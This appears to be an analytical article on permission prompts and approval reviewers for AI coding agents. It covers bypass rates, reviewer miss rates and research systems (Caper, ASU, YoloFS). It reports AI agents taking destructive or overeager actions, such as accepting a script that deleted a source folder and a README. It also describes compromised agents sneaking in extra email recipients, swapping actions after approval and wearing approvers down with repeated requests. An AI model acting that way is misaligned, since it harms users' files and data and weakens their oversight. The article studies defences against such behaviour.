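Amazon launched Kiro's model reviewer, "Approve for me", on 10 November, with the feature off by default. A user can turn it on for one chat or for all new chats. Giri and Raina don't explain the default, but Amazon had used the feature internally for only two weeks, which would be a good reason for caution.

The price may also discourage people from turning on Kiro's reviewer. Kiro charges a user's plan for each action it sends to the reviewer, and only paid users in two cloud regions can use the feature. A week before the August switch, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max and Team plans for reviews.

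Kiro shows permission prompts by default. Users who want fewer can turn on the reviewer and pay for its decisions, or trust every tool and avoid that cost. Giri and Raina present the reviewer as a way for people who trust every tool to return to having actions reviewed, but those people have already stopped seeing prompts and may feel little need to look for it.

### How many users leave a strict default?

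In its August announcement, Anthropic reported that 62% of Claude Code users had used `bypassPermissions` or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. It also said that 25% of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions`. The corresponding figure for Kiro's command-line version was 13.4%.

The 62% includes anyone who has ever stopped the prompts for a command such as `npm test`, or turned off all approval, even once in a throwaway folder. It shows that most users have at some point found the prompts excessive, but it doesn't show how many work without them.

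The 25% figure is more informative about exposure, but it counts sessions instead of people, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. Some of these sessions may also have run in isolated containers, where Anthropic considers the mode appropriate. The announcement doesn't separate those from sessions on a developer's own machine.

The 25% and 13.4% figures both show that many people had switched away from a strict default well before either vendor offered a model reviewer by default. They don't establish that Kiro's users are more cautious, because the products prompt for different actions and attract different users, and the Kiro figure covers a single week.

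### Does experience make users less careful?

The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces part of Anthropic's February 2026 usage study. In that study, experienced users auto-approved more sessions but also interrupted the agent in more of its turns (a turn is the agent's work in response to one message).

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* interprets this as a deliberate change of strategy, where experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder was more skeptical and wrote that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

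Counting interruptions per turn may exaggerate how much users supervise an agent. Suppose a new user's average turn contains 10 actions and an experienced user's contains 30. In the study, new users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. At those rates, the new user would interrupt once every 200 actions and the experienced user only once every 333, despite interrupting a larger share of turns. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, but Resilient Cyber doesn't compare turn length by experience.

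The experienced users in the study's approval figures, who had run about 750 sessions, are also unusual. The interruption data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025. If the approval data cover the same accounts, users who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Developers who disliked the agent, or had a bad accident with it, may have stopped long before then. The study therefore can't show that a typical user would change in the same way with practice.

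All of these users started in Manual mode, the default, so some of the increase may come from people who wanted fewer prompts from the start but took a while to change the setting.

### Why settings drift towards fewer prompts

Developers do change some defaults. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 27% said they usually used their tool's default model, and 73% said they matched the model to the difficulty of the task. Users are probably more likely to keep a permissive default, because it may cause no trouble for months, whereas a weak model gives poor answers immediately.

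Users are more likely to change a strict default than a permissive one, because a strict default annoys them many times a day. One of Amazon's internal testers counted 15 approval requests for basic steps in a single task, and none with the reviewer on. The delay before a user answers may be a bigger problem than the time spent answering. If a prompt appears two minutes after a developer goes to lunch, the agent can sit idle for an hour.

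A permission prompt also lets the user avoid the next one by saving an allow rule or switching to auto mode. The rule is harder to undo than the mode change, because one press of Shift+Tab switches back to Manual, while a saved rule stays in effect until the user remembers to delete it.

When a user approves a plan, the same answer also sets the permission mode for the work that follows. The first option normally approves the plan and continues in auto mode. If the session started with skip-permissions mode enabled, that option approves the plan and turns off further prompts. A user may have read the plan closely but given little thought to the mode that comes with it. A separate option lets the user approve the plan and then review each edit.

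A mode chosen for one task can also become the default for the next. Unless the user has set a fixed starting mode, the VS Code extension starts new conversations in the mode they last picked, if that was Manual, automatic edits or auto mode. It doesn't carry over `bypassPermissions`. The desktop app saves the choice for each folder. A developer who picks auto mode for one task may therefore keep it for later ones, and so may a developer who picks Manual for sensitive work.

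Loosening one control doesn't seem to lead people to tighten another. Wu and colleagues tested 110 pairings of a type of development work with a safeguard and found no significant link between greater autonomy and greater use of the safeguard. Most respondents (65%) wanted selective checking, with the agent stopping before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Prompting for every shell command involves far more checking than that, and skip-permissions mode involves less.

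### Is a strict default safer if it drives people to skip all checks?

The answer depends on how many people skip the checks and how well the others are protected. Let *s* be the share of dangerous actions that arise in sessions with no checks, and *m* the share of the rest that the remaining check misses. Then:

share of dangerous actions that run = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*

The table uses Anthropic's 25% as a rough value for *s*, which assumes that dangerous actions are equally common in every session. The miss rates for average users and the reviewer come from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. The 5% miss rate for careful users and the drop in skipping to 10% are invented.

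| Default | Sessions that skip all checks | Who reviews the rest, and what they miss | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Manual | 0% | Average users, 86% | 86% |
| Manual | 25% | Average users, 86% | 90% |
| Manual | 25% | Careful users, 5% | 29% |
| Auto mode | 25% | Model reviewer, 11% | 33% |
| Auto mode | 10% | Model reviewer, 11% | 20% |

If developers review commands as poorly as Anthropic's paid testers did, the strict default does worse than auto mode even when nobody skips the prompts, so it hardly matters whether strictness drives people to skip them. If the people who keep the prompts review carefully, it matters a great deal. Auto mode would then have to cut skipping from 25% to below about 20% to do better than the strict default.

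The 11% miss rate may also understate how often the reviewer approves unsafe actions, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. In the outside test with ambiguous requests, the reviewer approved 70% of the unsafe actions it received. A higher miss rate would strengthen the case for prompts if people handle the same requests better.

Some evidence suggests that repeated prompts lead users to bypass them. Giri and Raina say that many Kiro users trusted every tool after enough interruptions, and Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks. Both accounts come from companies promoting a model reviewer, but they are consistent with the complaints Zhong and colleagues collected.

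It's less clear that a new default will bring back people who skip permissions, because defaults mainly affect users who haven't already made a choice. Auto mode had been available for months when Anthropic reported the 25% figure, although users still had to opt in and pay for the reviews. Making the reviews free may win over more of these people than making auto mode the default.

A vendor can also keep Manual mode but reduce the number of prompts. For developers who want fewer interruptions and no model reviewer, Anthropic suggests combining Manual mode with a sandbox that lets shell commands run without a prompt. This might keep some people from bypassing checks altogether, but they would have to set it up themselves.

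### What data would settle it?

The best test would randomly assign new accounts to starting modes and leave users free to change them. The vendor would then count the harm in all of an account's sessions, including those in which the user had switched modes. If a strict default pushes people into `bypassPermissions`, the resulting accidents would count against the strict default. If the vendor instead compared sessions by mode, those accidents would count only against `bypassPermissions`.

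Anthropic's staggered rollout allows a weaker test without a new experiment. For several weeks after 14 August, Pro, Max and Team users had the new default and Enterprise users didn't. If skipping fell sharply in the first group and stayed level in the second, the default would be a likely cause. The August announcement couldn't include this comparison because it came out a week before the switch.

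It is also unclear whether auto mode makes developers more productive. Anthropic says that among Team and Enterprise customers who have adopted auto mode, people who use it produce about 25% more pull requests. But these users or their employers chose the mode. If the developers who opted in had always submitted 10 pull requests a week while their colleagues submitted 8, the first group would be 25% ahead even if auto mode had no effect.

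Heavy users, people with routine tasks and teams that already let agents run for hours all have more reason to adopt auto mode, and they may produce more pull requests even without it. Knowing how many pull requests the same people submitted before they switched would help. The count also doesn't show whether the pull requests were useful, since an agent can split the same work into more pieces.

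Fewer interruptions very plausibly do save time. The 25% just can't show how much.

### Does keeping a default authorize what runs under it?

In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) wrote that he had switched to auto mode in June knowing what it did and accepting responsibility for any mistake. He saw the August change differently because "a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

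Keeping the default is still arguably a form of consent. Claude Code displays a notice and the current mode, and a user can return to Manual with one keypress. Developers accept hundreds of defaults and could not work if each one needed a deliberate decision. After weeks of watching the agent run commands without asking, a user also knows roughly what the setting allows. If users would otherwise approve 97% of prompts, often by reflex, prompting for each action may not produce much more real consent than a default does.

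The argument against turning auto mode on by default is that people can agree only to what they understand. According to Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default*, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, said he and his team had used auto mode exclusively for many months. They know what auto mode's reviewer checks and where it fails. A user who saw one notice at the top of a session has the same setting without that knowledge.

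What a default covers can also change after the user accepts it. On 9 November, Anthropic changed auto mode so that mods, which are extensions to Claude Code that the agent can write itself, turn on without asking the user. A user who was content with auto mode in August hadn't agreed to that in any ordinary sense.

Anthropic's standard for the reviewer is that a vague request doesn't authorize a risky action. Leaving a setting unchanged is even less specific than a vague request. Keeping auto mode on can reasonably count as agreeing that a model will check the agent's work, and as permission for the ordinary steps a task needs, but it is weak evidence that the user authorized a deletion they never mentioned.

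An employee may not have chosen to keep the default. If an administrator sets auto mode for everyone in an organization, the administrator has accepted the review process on the company's behalf. The employee still decides what to ask the agent to do, but may never have had a say in who checks its actions.

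## Can a prompt show what a command will do?

A person or model reviewing a shell command usually sees the command but not its effects. In an example from *Shall We Approve?*, the command for a fresh build, `make clean && make`, deletes only the build folder in one project but the source code and the git history in another. As with `npm test`, the effect depends on a file that the prompt doesn't display.

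A longer prompt isn't necessarily clearer. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex prompt for replacing one word in a file. It showed a small script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The prompt could have shown the text before and after the change on one line.

### What prompts show now

The survey by Wang and colleagues also compares the amount of information in different approval prompts. Some contain only a request to allow an action. Claude Code shows the command by default, while Gemini CLI and Microsoft's Agent Framework can add an explanation of the risk. The most informative prompts show a diff or a plan, but products mostly use these for file edits and plans. Prompts for single commands are the most common and contain the least information.

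A file edit contains the change it will make, so a harness can display that change in advance. A risk explanation for a shell command is a prediction of what the command will do. It can help a user who doesn't know the command, but it can mislead them if the prediction is wrong.

A product could also prompt only for risky actions. Wang and colleagues call this risk-adaptive screening and report that a research system called RTBAS prevented every targeted attack in its tests with a 2% loss of usefulness. They write that the approach has "zero production adoption".

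That claim was doubtful when the survey appeared in May 2026. Anthropic had launched auto mode two months earlier, though only as a research preview. Auto mode doesn't fit the survey's definition exactly, because it doesn't normally prompt the user when it blocks a risky action. But according to the survey's own appendix, Codex approximates risk-adaptive approval and Cursor prompts when it estimates a high risk. Kiro's reviewer, launched in November, fits the definition better than auto mode because it can ask the user.

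Even with fewer prompts, reviewers still have to guess what a command will do. Three research designs published in 2026 address this problem. To compare them, suppose a user asks an agent to clean up a project's build files, and the agent proposes running the project's cleanup script. The script deletes the build files, but also the README and all the backup files. Zhong and colleagues used a project like this in their tests.

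### Running the command before deciding

*Shall We Approve?* presents a system called Caper, which runs a command in a reversible environment and lets a model judge the result. For the cleanup script, it would work like this:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container where the agent is working. It then runs the script there with the network disconnected, records what the script does, and holds back the output.
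2. It condenses the record into a short report. The report lists the deleted README and backups. In other cases it might include a diff of a changed file, an attempt to contact a server, or a read of a password file.
3. A reviewing model compares the report with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, the container keeps the changes and the agent receives the output. If the model objects, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. The agent could then delete only the build files.

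An approved command runs only once, so the user gets the same result the model reviewed. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the full record. The sandbox adds about half a second to an approved command, and the model's decision takes about three seconds.

The researchers tested Caper on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 tasks in which carrying out an ordinary development request carelessly would leak data, delete files or cause other harm. The second has 102 tasks in which a requested tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these also has a safe version, with the same request and command but a harmless tool, where blocking the command is a mistake.

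| Approval system | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode, with an OpenAI reviewing model | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS (described below) | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

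The study also included a rule-based checker and three safety models. None did better than auto mode on either set.

The researchers tested auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Anthropic's reviewing model, so the auto mode figures don't describe the product Anthropic sells. Caper used the same model, so a better model can't explain the drop from 62.7% to 6.9% inside Claude Code. Most of the drop probably comes from the report, although the two systems also gave the model different instructions.

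The hidden-harm tasks are the worst case for a reviewer that sees only text, because the researchers designed them so that neither the request nor the command contains any sign of harm. SABER is a fairer comparison because other researchers created it, and Caper's advantage on it is smaller. The Caper team corrected SABER's scoring after finding false alarms. Under the original scoring, harm rates were 9.0% for Caper and 16.0% for auto mode.

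Another test compares observed effects with predictions. With neither, Caper's reviewing model allowed harm in 17.6% of the hidden-harm tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With a prediction from a model that had read the command and the scripts it used, the reviewer allowed harm in only 3.9% of the hidden-harm tasks but still blocked 61.8% of the twins. With observed effects, it allowed harm in 7.8% of the hidden-harm tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the twins.

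The difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks and may be due to chance, but the difference in mistaken blocks is much too large for that. Those mistaken blocks are a reason for caution about prompts that explain risk. If the prompts' warnings were wrong as often as these predictions led the model to block harmless commands, users would probably learn to ignore them.

Caper also hindered some useful work. On SABER, the agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks with Caper and 57.4% with no approval system. Caper blocked at least one command in nearly four fifths of the tasks, although the agent could often continue another way.

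### Approving one exact action

A prompt can also mislead if a compromised agent writes its own description of the action, or if the action changes after the user approves it. *Approve What, Exactly?* tests a defence called ASU (Agent Step-Up) against both problems. ASU is a gateway, a program on a separate machine that carries out actions for the agent.

The agent sends the gateway a proposed tool call. The gateway converts it into a standard description that includes every argument, then computes a digital fingerprint that changes if any detail changes. It writes an approval card from this description and shows it on the user's phone, with the agent's own explanation in a box marked untrusted. If the user approves, the phone signs the fingerprint, and the gateway runs the stored call. If the agent has since sent different arguments, the gateway refuses them.

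In one test, the user wanted to email a report to their boss, but a compromised agent added a blind copy to another address. The researchers asked 15 language models to act as approvers. All 15 approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, which left out the extra recipient, but refused it when they saw the card.

Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% of the time when judging from the agent's description and 98% when judging from the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when judging from the card, and none when judging from the description. Most of those refusals happened because the test used placeholder text instead of a real message. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

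Tying the approval to one action also worked. In scripted attacks that changed an action after approval or reused an old approval, the attacker always succeeded when the approval wasn't tied to the action, and never succeeded against ASU. The researchers also examined approvals in toolkits for building agents. In four of the eight approval mechanisms they could measure, the action could change after approval. They didn't test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

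None of this would save the README. The card would show the command that starts the cleanup script, and the gateway would make sure that exactly this command ran. But the "effect" the user approves is the tool call, not the script's deletions. The design works better for an email or a payment, where the recipient, the amount and the message describe nearly everything that will happen. For scripts, a gateway would need something like Caper's report as well.

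### When simulated approvers get tired

*Approve What, Exactly?* simulates user fatigue. Under its central assumptions, attacks succeeded 35% of the time when the system asked about everything and 62% when it never asked. Asking only about payment amounts and new payees lowered the success rate to 31%. Of those 31 percentage points, 25 came from actions that now ran without a prompt, so the simulated user mistakenly approved very little.

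The fatigue rates are assumptions, so the difference between 31% and 35% is not a sound basis for choosing a product's settings. The simulation still shows that a policy can nearly eliminate mistaken approvals while letting many attacks through.

Better cards also didn't solve the problem of repeated requests. When a compromised agent could keep asking without limit, the simulated approver eventually gave in every time. With ASU's limits in place, attacks still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

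### Keeping changes provisional

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent sees its changes as if they had happened. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent a summary of what changed, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept them on the user's behalf.

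Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS handles reads differently. When a command tries to open a file that needs permission, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user about that file by name. This prompt shows an actual effect, so a user can judge whether a build needs to read their login key without understanding the build script.

In the cleanup script test, Claude Code ran the script under YoloFS, noticed the unexpected deletions in the summary and restored the earlier snapshot. Without YoloFS, it ran the script and didn't prevent the damage. Codex asked to run the script outside its sandbox, but its permission prompt didn't mention the README.

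The cleanup script was one of 11 tasks with hidden damage. Under YoloFS, Claude Code undid the damage in eight of them. In the other three, it saw the changes but treated them as part of the job. One of these was a deployment script that copied the source folder and then deleted the original. YoloFS was still holding the changes back, so a user could have rejected them.

These projects had only 10 to 41 lines because the researchers wanted unexpected changes to be easier for the agent to notice. A deleted README would be much harder to spot in a real build, which can change thousands of files.

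The Caper paper ran a larger test on an imitation of YoloFS, using a different agent model, and 35.3% of the hidden-harm tasks ended in damage. It assessed the changes before the user's final review, so in the real system this figure would be the share of tasks in which the user still had to notice the damage.

In another test, on 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. The average number of requests to the user fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, the same as for Codex. A program answered these requests, allowing each one and choosing "don't ask again" where it could, so the test doesn't measure how well people answer.

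### Effects that leave the machine

A snapshot can restore a local file, but it can't recall an email or bring back a branch deleted from a shared server. All three incidents of overeager behavior from Anthropic's log involved systems beyond the developer's own files.

Caper disconnects the network during the trial run, so a command that deletes a remote branch would fail. The report would show an attempt to contact the server, but not what the server would have done. *Shall We Approve?* suggests sending such requests to a stand-in server that records them and returns placeholder answers. The record would show what the agent tried to send, but not that a cluster job belongs to a colleague, or how many customer records a live database would lose. A team could build a realistic test copy of each system, but that would cost much more.

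Letting the trial run contact selected servers would help with package installation, because the downloaded files stay in the container and disappear if Caper restores the snapshot. It wouldn't be safe for commands meant to change something outside the container. For those commands, tying the approval to one exact action is more useful than a trial run. A user who sees the branch and the server named in the request knows most of what matters, provided that exact request is what runs.

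A trial run also shows only what the command did that time. A script might behave differently on another day or with different data, so approving a command after a trial run shouldn't automatically approve it the next time.

### Would people read a report of effects?

None of the three papers tested whether people make better decisions with these designs. Caper's reviewer was a model. The approvers in *Approve What, Exactly?* were language models or simulated people. The researchers assumed that one simulated person would miss a changed name in an email address 20% of the time.

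Showing a command's effects in the prompt would probably help somewhat. "README deleted" is easier to understand than a script, and it gives a developer something specific to object to. Users already reject plans far more often than commands, though not necessarily because they read plans more carefully. A better description won't help someone who approves prompts without reading them.

The designs also differ in when a command's effects are reviewed and who reviews them. YoloFS replaces many small decisions with a review at the end, when the user may face a long list of changes and want to finish. Caper has a model read the reports, and the model could pass only the doubtful ones to a person. That person would see few reports, each with a specific reason for concern, but would depend on the model to recognise the doubtful ones. In the deployment example, Claude Code had the right information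 and still accepted the loss of the source folder.
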